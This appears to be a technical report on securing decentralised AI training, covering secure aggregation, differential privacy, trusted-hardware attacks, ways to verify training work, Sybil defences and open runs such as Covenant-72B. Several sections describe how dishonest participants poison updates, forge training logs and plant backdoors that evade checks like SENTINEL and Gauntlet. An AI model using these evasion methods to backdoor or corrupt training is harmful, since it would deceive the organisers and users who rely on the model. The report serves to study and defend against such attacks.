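The server adds 7, 9 and 5 to get 21, the same total as 5 + 7 + 9. Real systems draw masks from a huge range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so every possible message is equally likely, whatever value it hides.

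Phones often drop out, and then the masks no longer cancel. If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server gets 7 + 9 = 16, although A's and B's actual values add up to 12. The extra 4 comes from the masks they shared with C (−2 + 6). To prepare for this, each participant splits the secret behind its masks into shares and gives one to each of the others. A certain number of shares is enough to rebuild the secret, but any fewer reveal nothing. A and B can therefore help the server remove C's masks.

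But if C was only slow, its message of 5 may arrive after the server has learned C's masks, and the server can then work out the 9. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, private mask and gives the others shares of it too. The others help the server rebuild either C's pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both.

Secure aggregation cannot protect a participant if everyone else colludes with the server. If B tells the server its masks, the mask between A and C still hides A's value. If C also reveals its masks, the server can compute A's value as 7 − 4 + 2 = 5. A server that can invent participants could learn a real phone's value by grouping it with only fake ones. A smaller group can also expose others if it holds enough shares to rebuild their secrets.

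The pairwise method scales poorly to large groups, since 1,000 participants form 499,500 pairs. It also conflicts with sending only the largest entries of an update, because masks fill every entry with random numbers. To combine the two, participants would have to agree in advance on which entries to send.

The main limitation of secure aggregation is that it does not protect the sum. Shrikanth and colleagues needed only the average for their attack, so it would work just as well if every individual update were hidden.

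### Limiting what a result can reveal

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever method they use. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

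A small ε means strong privacy. With ε = 1, a result that has a 10% chance without your data has at most about a 27% chance with it. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit and should be far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

The choice of whose data the definition covers affects both privacy and accuracy. For phones, "one person's data" usually means everything on one phone. If the participants are hospitals, a guarantee for each participant would hide whether a whole hospital took part. That is more protection than patients need, and it would reduce accuracy far more than a guarantee for each patient.

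Training usually achieves differential privacy by clipping and adding noise. Each update x is shortened to at most length C:

x ← x · min(1, C / ‖x‖)

The server sums the n updates, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ · C to every parameter, and divides by n. Clipping keeps any one participant from changing the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of participants. Suppose C is 1, σ is 5 and the model has a million parameters. With 10,000 participants, the noise in each parameter of the average is 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005, and the whole noise vector has length 0.5. That is large compared with the average update, whose length is at most 1, but the noise partly cancels out over many rounds. With ten participants, the noise has length 500, at least 500 times the length of the average update.

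Each round a person takes part in reveals a little more about their data. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a common measure of this leakage, uses a number ρ that adds up across rounds. If every round gets fresh noise, each one adds 1 / (2σ²), so with σ = 5, a phone that takes part in eight rounds has a total ρ of 0.16.

The amount of noise in the sum also depends on who adds it. If participants do not trust the server, each can add the full noise to its own update. With n participants, the noise in the sum is then √n times as large, or 100 times with 10,000 participants. With secure aggregation, each participant can add only a small part of the noise. That part barely protects its update, but the masks hide the update until it has been added to the others. The sum will have too little noise if many participants drop out or leave out their share.

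### Trusted hardware and physical attacks

Trusted hardware encrypts the memory of the program that processes private data, to keep the data from the machine's owner. It also computes a fingerprint of the program and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip, so others can check which program is running before they send any data.

Google's new keyboard system, described by Daly and colleagues, adds a key service that runs in trusted hardware. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. The key service releases the decryption key only to a program on that list and, as far as possible, ends access after a set time, such as 30 days.

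The system also has to control how a program recovers from a crash. If the program repeated a round with fresh noise, the operator could average the two results and cancel some of the noise. For example, a program that publishes a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 may restart from a point saved after round 200. It may not restart from an earlier point, because it would then publish the round 200 model again with fresh noise.

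In October 2025, researchers published three attacks on this kind of hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three place a small device between the processor and its memory. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which an attacker can exploit by watching or redirecting the traffic. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the others cost under $1,000. TEE.fail recovered secret keys from programs protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the two technologies in Google's system. It also obtained keys that Intel machines use to prove what they are running. An attacker with these keys could pass off a different program as an approved one.

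Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their chips are meant to resist. This is awkward for users because the hardware is supposed to guard against the company running the data centre, which has physical access to the machines. The attacks do not work remotely, so guards, locks and inspections still help, but users have to take these on trust.

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, has used federated learning since 2017. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced Gboard's first model with a formal privacy guarantee, which predicted the next word for people typing in Spanish. Google later extended these guarantees to all of Gboard's next-word prediction models.

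Daly and colleagues compared a new English model, trained in trusted hardware, with the one then in use, in a test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the number of corrections stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months. The table converts the published values of ρ into ε, using ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) and a δ of one in ten billion. More exact methods give slightly lower values of ε.

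| Gboard model | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 2022 | 0.81 | 9.4 |
| English, previous production model | 0.641 | 8.3 |
| English, trained in trusted hardware, 2026 | 0.215 | 4.7 |

Even the best of these guarantees, ε = 4.7, allows a result to be about 100 times as likely with someone's data as without it. This limit is for the worst case, and most people's data probably reveals far less.

The improvement came largely from better scheduling. In the old system, phones computed gradients whenever they were charging and on Wi-Fi, so some took part often and others never. Over 38 days, a Japanese model was trained on data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Because the data is already on the server, the program can also spread each phone's contributions evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training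 an English model, a phone contributed at most three times instead of eight, which reduced the noise setting needed for the same privacy from 9.54 to 5.16.

Google now uses the system in production, but only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Much larger models would probably need GPUs inside the trusted hardware. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes another approach, in which Gboard's models also learn from artificial text.

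Differential privacy can also make more data available. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), privacy rules had limited the SwiftKey keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier. With differential privacy, its developers could train on recent typing.

### Why hidden updates are hard to filter

In the earlier example of a false update, four honest participants sent values between 0.9 and 1.3, and an attacker sent −29.3 to make the average −5. Using the median instead would have kept the result within the honest participants' range. With secure aggregation, the server sees only five random-looking numbers and their sum, −25, so it cannot compute the median or identify the attacker.

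Noise also makes honest updates differ more, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Suppose 100 participants each add noise with variance s² to all d parameters. In a plain average, the squared error from the noise is d · s² / 100. Robust rules guarantee a squared error of at most κ times the spread of the honest updates, and κ is at least 0.125 when 10 of the participants are attackers. The noise alone adds about d · s² to that spread, so the guarantee allows an error 12.5 times as large as the plain average's. If the number of participants doubled and the share of attackers stayed the same, the plain average's error would halve, but the robust rule's limit would not change.

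In a separate 2023 paper, Allouah and colleagues proved that any method must lose some accuracy if it both tolerates Byzantine participants and protects each honest participant's data from everyone else, including the server. The loss grows with the share of attackers and the strength of the privacy guarantee.

The proof does not rule out methods that reveal less to the server or add the noise later. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Some combine bucketing with secure aggregation, so the server sees only the average of each small group, not individual updates. In CafCor, participants coordinate their noise so that much of it cancels, but the method assumes that the server follows the procedure. The RING attack uses the same idea of cancelling noise to hide a backdoor.

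In EIFFeL and DP-BREM+, participants prove that their hidden updates meet certain conditions, such as a maximum length, without revealing the updates. With a limit of 2 in the example, the attacker could send −2 but not −29.3, and the average would be 0.46 instead of −5, still less than half the honest average of 1.075. An attacker can also stay within a length limit by sending small, consistently biased updates or some backdoors. In DP-BREM+, each participant's traffic grows with the size of the model and the number of participants.

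Trusted hardware avoids much of the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them, because a program inside it can check every update without showing any to the operator. In Google's system, phones upload text rather than gradients, so an attacker who controls a phone can submit false text but cannot choose the phone's update. Both advantages disappear if someone breaks the hardware's security.

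### Computing a median in secret

Giskard, which Touat and colleagues published in June 2026, computes a median without a server or trusted hardware. It counts how many values lie at or below a given number, uses the count to halve the search range, and repeats, without ever sorting the values.

In the same five-participant example, with a range from −2 to 2 and no noise for now, the first question is how many values are at or below 0. All four honest participants answer 0, meaning that their values are above it. Even if the attacker answers 1, the count is below 3, the majority of five, so the median must be above 0. The next question is how many values are at or below 1. Two honest participants answer 1, so the attacker's answer decides whether the count reaches 3. If the attacker always answers 1, the search ends near 1.0, and if it always answers 0, near 1.1. The attacker can't shift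 the result further, because each of its answers changes the count by at most one. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of 0.004.

To hide the answers, each participant splits its 0 or 1 into shares and sends them to a small, randomly chosen committee. The members jointly check that each hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by testing whether b · (1 − b) is zero, and they replace any invalid answer with 0. They then add up the shares and pass the hidden total up a tree of committees. The last committee adds noise and reveals only the noisy count. Adding noise only after counting generally distorts the result less than having each participant add noise to its own update.

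The security proof requires that fewer than a quarter of participants are dishonest and that the attacker chose them before the start. Honest participants' messages must also arrive within a known time, and every participant must have a verified key. A training run that admits strangers could not easily keep the dishonest share below a quarter, because one person could register many times.

Giskard spreads the work better than its competitors. With a million participants, 1% of them dishonest, the busiest participant handles 722 times less traffic than if one committee did everything. Even so, with 10% dishonest, the busiest participant would send and receive 1.99 terabytes to compute the median of a single parameter, which would take more than four hours at 1 gigabit per second. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one training step for a model with a million parameters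 would take about 500 years at that speed. These figures are calculated estimates, not measurements from a live run with a million machines.

The noise is a further obstacle, because the privacy budget has to cover every count. For T rounds, d parameters and N questions per median, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of

√(T · d · N / (2ρ))

With 1,000 rounds, a million parameters, ten questions and a ρ of 1, the error is about 71,000. Among a million participants, that is 7% of the count and uses up part of the margin for attackers, but among 10,000 it would be about seven times the count, too large for the count to be usable.

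Touat and colleagues tested Giskard's accuracy without the cryptography. On handwritten characters, with 11,850 participants and 24% of them dishonest, Giskard did best in 11 of 12 comparisons with methods in which participants add their own noise. When attackers reversed their updates, it reached about 91% accuracy, roughly 56 points more than the other methods at ε = 10. A stronger attack cut its accuracy to 63% at ε = 100, while the others fell to 16% or less. But ε = 100 provides no meaningful privacy, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³.

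## How can anyone check the computation of a stranger?

Robust rules and length limits deal with the numbers a participant sends, but they don't show that the participant did any training. A participant in an open run can process half its batch to save electricity, resend a neighbour's update as its own, or invent numbers that look ordinary. It has a motive to do so if the organisers pay for contributions. The most direct test is to repeat the calculation and compare the results. Anyone with a suitable machine can do this if the training data is public.

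Copying is the easiest form of cheating to prevent. If each participant is assigned a different batch, a copied update belongs to the wrong batch and fails the check. Participants can also publish a hash of their update before anyone reveals theirs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same code, so participants can't replace their update with a copy after seeing someone else's.

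Full duplication, in which a second machine repeats each machine's work, halves the useful work. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared it with their own method, duplication caught every attack but processed 6,483 tokens per second instead of 12,966. Duplication also doesn't show which machine is wrong when two disagree, and two machines with the same owner can agree on a false result.

### Checking a random share

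Suppose a participant falsifies k steps and a checker repeats each step with probability q. The chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The table applies this to a run of 10,000 steps in which the checker repeats 2%.

| Falsified steps | Share of the run | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | Almost certain |

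Light checking is enough to deter a lazy participant, who has to skip many steps to save much work. But a saboteur may need to corrupt only one step, and a 2% audit would miss a backdoor planted in a single round 98 times out of 100. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for a similar reason, since some attacks do their damage within a few steps.

The longer a run is, the smaller the share of its steps a checker needs to audit. To have a 95% chance of catching a participant that falsifies 1% of steps, a checker needs to audit about 299 randomly chosen steps, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million. But the participant must not know in advance which steps the checker will choose, so it should have to commit to its results before then, for example by publishing their hashes.

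The checker can be slow because it repeats only a small part of the computation. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), GPUs train the model while much slower trusted hardware recomputes a small random selection of steps. The trusted hardware stops the run if its result differs from the GPUs' by more than a set tolerance.

A checker also needs to know that the steps it repeats belong to the run that produced the final model. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer record a fingerprint of the parameters at every step and link the fingerprints in a signed chain. The trainer makes each fingerprint by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, narrower table and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change confined to a few parameters would show up in the fingerprint. A cheating trainer therefore has to change many parameters, which a replay is more likely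 to expose. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. However, the fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine, and the method assumes that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour.

### Why honest machines disagree

The simplest audit, demanding identical numbers, can reject honest work because rounding often makes two machines' results differ slightly. If computers kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would round back to 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split it differently, so their totals can differ.

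ByteDance's engineers fix the order of additions when they look for faulty chips, but different kinds of chips can still produce different results. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of these differences. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different chips also draw different random numbers from the same seed. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that such differences can accumulate over a run until the resulting models behave differently.

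Hashes make this problem worse, because a change in the last digit of one parameter produces a completely different hash. A checker can instead compare the parameters directly and accept small differences, but a dishonest trainer could then make small changes without being caught. The tolerance must also be larger when the checker repeats a longer stretch of the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors increased when the checker recomputed more steps or more layers at a time. Shorter stretches keep the errors small, but the trainer then has to compute hashes more often, which slows training.

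Another solution is to make all the chips produce the same result. Gensyn's software library RepOps fixes the order of every sum and the rounding of every multiplication, sets extremely small numbers to zero on all chips, and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on a T4, which has less memory. At that time RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU.

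Gensyn has since extended the method to a cluster. In September 2026 it released Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, along with its training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the result bit by bit. Donaghy and colleagues want exact agreement because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, which a check based on probabilities might miss. No volunteer can repeat the whole run on one machine, so confidence in the run depends on how many steps volunteers check between them.

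### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Exact agreement between honest computers also lets a weak computer settle disputes between more powerful ones. In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to at least two participants, and a referee steps in only if their results differ. The idea dates from 2013, and Verde adapts it to machine learning.

Suppose the job has 8,000 steps. Each participant saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends their hashes to the referee. If the hashes match at step 2,400 but differ at step 2,800, both participants repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps before the first hash that differs, which identifies a single disputed step. Each participant has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the job.

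The participants next send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation they disagree on. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, each has to show where the input came from. The referee performs the operation itself, for example one matrix multiplication, only if they agree on everything except the output. This takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

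The client gets the right result if at least one participant is honest, even if most are not. But the client pays for at least two complete computations, and RepOps slows both. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of running the job once without verification. If all the participants are dishonest and return the same false result, no dispute arises. This risk is greater when supposedly independent participants rent machines from the same data centre.

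### Training logs that attackers could forge

When only one party trains a model, nobody else is there to dispute the result. In 2021, researchers proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and of the examples used between them so that a checker can repeat selected parts of the training. They argued from experiments that forging a log would take as much computation as training the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists defending distributed training against corruption among the possible uses of proof-of-learning.

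Within the year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, refuted the argument that forging a training log takes as much work as honest training. They started from a finished model and altered training examples until the examples appeared to produce whatever intermediate models they wanted. The forged log passed the check and took significantly less work than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found further weaknesses. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

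The attack by Zhang and colleagues relies on the attacker being able to choose examples. Participants can't do this if the run assigns their data in advance, so random audits of assigned work are more reliable than logs of a training run that the trainer designed alone.

### Fingerprints of generated text

In distributed reinforcement learning, participants send written answers, and the operator wants to know whether they used the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that tolerates rounding differences. Rounding mostly disturbs small numbers, so the method records only the large ones. After every 32 tokens, the participant takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer of activations, along with their positions, and sends the coefficients of the polynomial that passes through these 128 points. This fingerprint takes 258 bytes, with 2 for each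 coefficient and 2 for a number needed to decode them.

The checker runs the finished text through the model and compares the large values. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. It rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

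In tests with different GPUs and software, honest participants never had more than 28 mismatches. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests. Smaller changes, such as slight further training of the model, are harder to detect.

A more serious limitation for training is that the fingerprint shows which model processed the text, not which model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can generate answers with a cheap model, run them once through the expensive one, and pass the check. An attacker could likewise hand-write one of the poisoned solutions described earlier and obtain a valid fingerprint for it. Preventing this requires a separate check that the model would plausibly have generated that text.

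### Proofs that need no repetition

A cryptographic proof would let anyone confirm a computation without repeating it or seeing the data. The prover rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value, then answers random questions about the equations. One common technique checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds, each of which halves the problem. A false sum would almost certainly fail. These proofs don't require an honest majority or trusted hardware.

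The difficulty is the prover's workload. GPUs are built for 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured a system that proves single fine-tuning steps, each of which changes only a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving a step on 64 tokens took 38 seconds, 5,000 times as long as running the step. Proving a step on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, 11,100 times as long as running it. The system's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000. Even at a factor of 5,000, proving a month of computing would take the same machine about 417 years.

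Training a whole model is harder to prove than changing an add-on. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Such a proof confirms that a secret model performs as claimed, but it does not show how it was trained or rule out a backdoor.

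### Participants who check one another

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) pairs audits with a robust rule in a system with no server. Each participant combines one piece of everyone's gradients using centred clipping, which limits how far any update can pull the result.

Before exchanging gradients, all participants publish hashes of them. After the step, they jointly draw random numbers that none of them can predict or control to choose one or more validators. In the next step, each validator recomputes another participant's earlier gradient instead of computing its own. If it finds a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation, and the group bans either the cheater or the false accuser.

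A participant might also falsify the piece it combines for the others. Checking this directly would mean sending everyone's gradients to everyone. But if gᵢ is participant i's gradient for that piece, x the combined result and τ the clipping limit, centred clipping run to completion satisfies

sum over i of (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

The participants draw a random direction, and each publishes one number measuring how far its own term in the sum points in that direction. If the numbers do not add up to zero, at least one participant has lied. The resources needed for this check do not depend on the size of the model.

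With 16 participants, 7 of them malicious, and one validator per step, an attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of being chosen for a check, and 9 of the 15 possible validators are honest. An attacker who cheats at every step therefore has about a 4% chance of being caught at each one. In experiments with an image classifier, the group usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. One validator was enough against every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which keeps its false results within the normal variation among honest ones and required two validators. Two validators use an eighth of the group's computing power.

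Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, seven of them attackers. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted from scratch. The test left out the attacks that hide among honest updates. ALBERT-large is also very small by current standards, and the method requires every participant to have access to all the training data. Comparing hashes works only if honest machines produce identical bits, so a group with mixed hardware would need something like RepOps.

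### Checks between pipeline stages

A robust rule can't filter what one pipeline stage sends to the next, because there is no set of comparable updates to combine. An audit an hour later comes too late for the stages that have already used a false activation. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis published in March 2026, therefore checks the signals as they travel. Trusted verifiers between the stages pass on all the traffic and keep a running average of the activations h:

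m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · (average of h over the stage's machines)

They do the same for the gradients that come back. For each new message, a verifier measures the distance from the running average in four ways, including by counting how many entries have changed sign. It flags the message if any distance is unusual compared with recent ones. If half of the recent distances lie between 9 and 11 and the median is 10, the verifier initially flags anything outside 10 ± 1.5 × (11 − 9), or 7 to 13. It then widens or narrows this range to keep false alarms rare.

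Five violations lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps cancel one violation. A distance 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. Verifiers also warn later stages about a flagged message, so those stages don't blame honest machines for errors they inherited.

The table gives results for a 600-million-parameter model on 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. The F1 score is 100% if the verifiers flag every malicious machine and no honest ones.

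| What the malicious machines sent | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 100% | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 88% | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses do little harm. But flipping the signs raised the loss by 0.17, and SENTINEL didn't prevent any of that increase.

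The paper's introduction overstates the overall results by giving F1 scores above 90%. The scores were 87% to 90% when attackers mixed methods. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters on 176 machines, the score was 80%, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. False accusations can also be common. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of the eight machines that the verifiers identified as malicious were honest.

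The method depends on strong assumptions. The verifiers must be trustworthy, although they need only ordinary processors and cost about an eighth as much per hour as a training machine. Everyone must be honest during a warm-up of about 1,000 steps, because that is when the verifiers learn what normal messages look like. Attackers must not coordinate too closely, since false accusations rose significantly when more than 60% of them acted together.

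Each stage also needs an honest majority, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. The experiment placed exactly two attackers among the eight machines in each of 16 stages. If the same 32 attackers were assigned to stages at random, they would make up at least half of some stage more than 80% of the time. With 100 machines per stage and the same share of attackers, this would almost never happen.

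### One attacker, many names

Several of these methods need an honest majority, but one person can gain a majority by registering many machines, which is called a Sybil attack. Banning an attacker achieves little if it can return under a new name. The main defences all require participants to commit some resource for each additional identity.

The organisers can check identities and admit each person or company only once. This would make an open run much less open, and attackers could still borrow or buy other people's identities.

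With **proof of work**, newcomers do computation instead of showing documents. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring a newcomer to compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before the group uses any of its work. Someone with one computer can't do this for 50 fake participants at once, so an attacker's influence stays in proportion to its computing power. But attackers can rent computing power. Dolatabadi and colleagues price a suitable cloud machine at $1.21 an hour, so matching 128 honest machines would cost about $155 an hour, which many attackers could afford.

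Organisers can also require a **deposit** that a participant loses if it cheats. Suppose falsifying a step saves a participant an amount g, and an audit catches it with probability q. Cheating then loses money on average if the deposit D satisfies

q · D > (1 − q) · g

If 2% of steps are audited, the deposit has to be more than 49 times what a machine saves by skipping one step. This can deter people who want to be paid without doing the work, but not a saboteur who values a backdoor more than the deposit. Taking someone's deposit also requires an accurate check, such as an exact recomputation, rather than a statistical alarm that sometimes flags more honest machines than dishonest ones.

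**Reputation** gives more influence to participants with a long record of correct work, so a new participant has little. An attacker can build up a good record first and cheat later, especially near the end of a run, when it has little use left for its reputation. In experiments by Gorbunov and colleagues, the attackers behaved honestly for at least the first 1,000 steps, then all attacked at once. The group still caught them because it chose whom to check at random, regardless of past behaviour.

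## What happened in training runs held over the public internet?

To guard against dishonest strangers, some organisers of internet training runs admitted only participants they had approved, while others let anyone apply and relied on software to keep out bad work. The table compares four runs that trained a language model from scratch. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

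| Run | Parameters | Training text | Participants | Main safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved only, up to 14 machines at once | Vetting | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved only | Vetting | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Open, up to 20 counted per round | A validator scored the updates | 67.1% on MMLU |
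| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | Open, about 60 outside machines at once | Software checks, credentials, and averaging on the company's own machines | Loss of 2.41 |

The Covenant team ran all three MMLU tests itself, using the same software settings where it could.

### Runs with approved participants

The company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, a training run whose participants supplied up to 112 H100 GPUs. They used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates after every 100 local steps. *Covenant-72B* cites an average for this run of 38 minutes of computing followed by 8.3 minutes of communication, so the GPUs were busy about 82% of the time.

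In Consilience, a training run organised by Nous Research, participants exchanged compressed updates after every step instead of training separately for long stretches. The Covenant team tested a checkpoint from the first part of the run, while it was still going on, and found that its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The low score is therefore weak evidence about vetting or training over the internet.

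Prime Intellect also ran INTELLECT-2, which used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part, and in December 2025 called it the largest decentralised run of its kind. Generating solutions to problems took four times as much computing as training on them. Machines can generate solutions with a slightly outdated model while the new one downloads, so slow links do less harm than in ordinary training. TOPLOC suits this kind of run because it fingerprints generated text. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

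### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI published its report on Covenant-72B in March 2026. Anyone could join the training run, but each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, NVIDIA data-centre processors, and few individuals own such machines. With 20 participants, the run used at least 160 B200s, about as many as a medium-sized company cluster. Its 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each would have taken three months without interruptions.

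On average, 24.4 participants sent an update in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. The team counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on their identities on the Bittensor blockchain. It calls this a lower bound because an identity can pass to a new owner, but one person can register several identities, so the number of independent participants could be lower than 70.

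People still had to manage the run. When fewer participants joined than planned, the team extended the training schedule to reach the intended amount of text. When progress later slowed, the team reduced the size of the shared model's update steps by about a third.

The table compares the finished model with two trained in conventional clusters, LLM360 K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The second column gives Covenant-72B's scores before a final phase of training on higher-quality data.

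| Test | Covenant-72B before final phase | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came entirely from the final phase of training, which made up just over 1% of the training text and included instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase, it was three points behind both other models. The comparison therefore partly reflects differences in training data. Llama 2 also had nearly twice as much text, which favoured it on the other tests. The results support the team's claim that an open run can produce a model about as good as one from a conventional run of similar size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023,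 and leading models have improved a great deal since then.

### How Gauntlet chose whose updates to use

The run's main safeguard was a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its first use, in an open run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The scores determined whose updates entered the average and how many Bittensor tokens each participant earned.

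The validator starts with checks that take little computing. It confirms that an update arrived on time and has the right format. Each participant also sends a few parameters from its own copy of the model, and the validator rejects copies that are more than about three steps away from the correct one.

The main test is more expensive, so the validator applies it to only a few participants per round. It measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after applying a participant's update Δ to the model w:

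loss score = loss(w) − loss(w − β · Δ)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. The number β makes the trial step smaller than a real training step. A single participant's update is noisier than an average of updates, so a large step could make a good update look bad.

A copied update would pass this test. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own text and measures the loss score on that text as well. An honest participant's update should help more with the text it trained on than with random text. The validator keeps a running record μ for each participant:

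μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · s

Here s is +1 if the update helped more with the assigned text and −1 if it helped more with the random text, and γ sets how slowly old results fade. If an honest participant's updates help more with its assigned text in 80% of tests, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a participant ignores its assigned text, +1 and −1 are equally likely and μ stays near zero. In the first version, each failed quick check also multiplied μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduced it to about a third.

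Loss scores from different rounds are hard to compare because they change as the model improves, so Gauntlet uses only their ranking within a round. It treats each round of tests like a match and updates every participant's skill rating, as in chess. Lidin and colleagues multiply this rating by μ to get the final score.

The first version also discouraged people from splitting their hardware among several identities. It paid each identity in proportion to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. Suppose a participant could score 10 points above the lowest with one identity, or 5 points above it with each of two. The single identity would count for 10² = 100, and the pair for 5² + 5² = 50. This works only if splitting the hardware lowers the scores that much.

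The highest-scoring participants' updates then count equally in the average. The Covenant run also scaled updates relative to their median length, so that a very long one could not dominate the average.

### What Gauntlet can miss

Gauntlet measures whether an update improves predictions on a small sample of text, and whether the participant probably used the text it was given. It deliberately does not check that the participant followed the training procedure, because Lidin and colleagues want to reward people who find better settings or process more text than required.

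A backdoor could leave all of these measurements unchanged. If an attacker trained honestly on its assigned text and then added the backdoor, the loss would still fall on random text and fall more on the assigned text, and the length of the update would look normal. Unless the validator's sample contained the trigger, the attacker would keep its high score and could add to the backdoor in every round.

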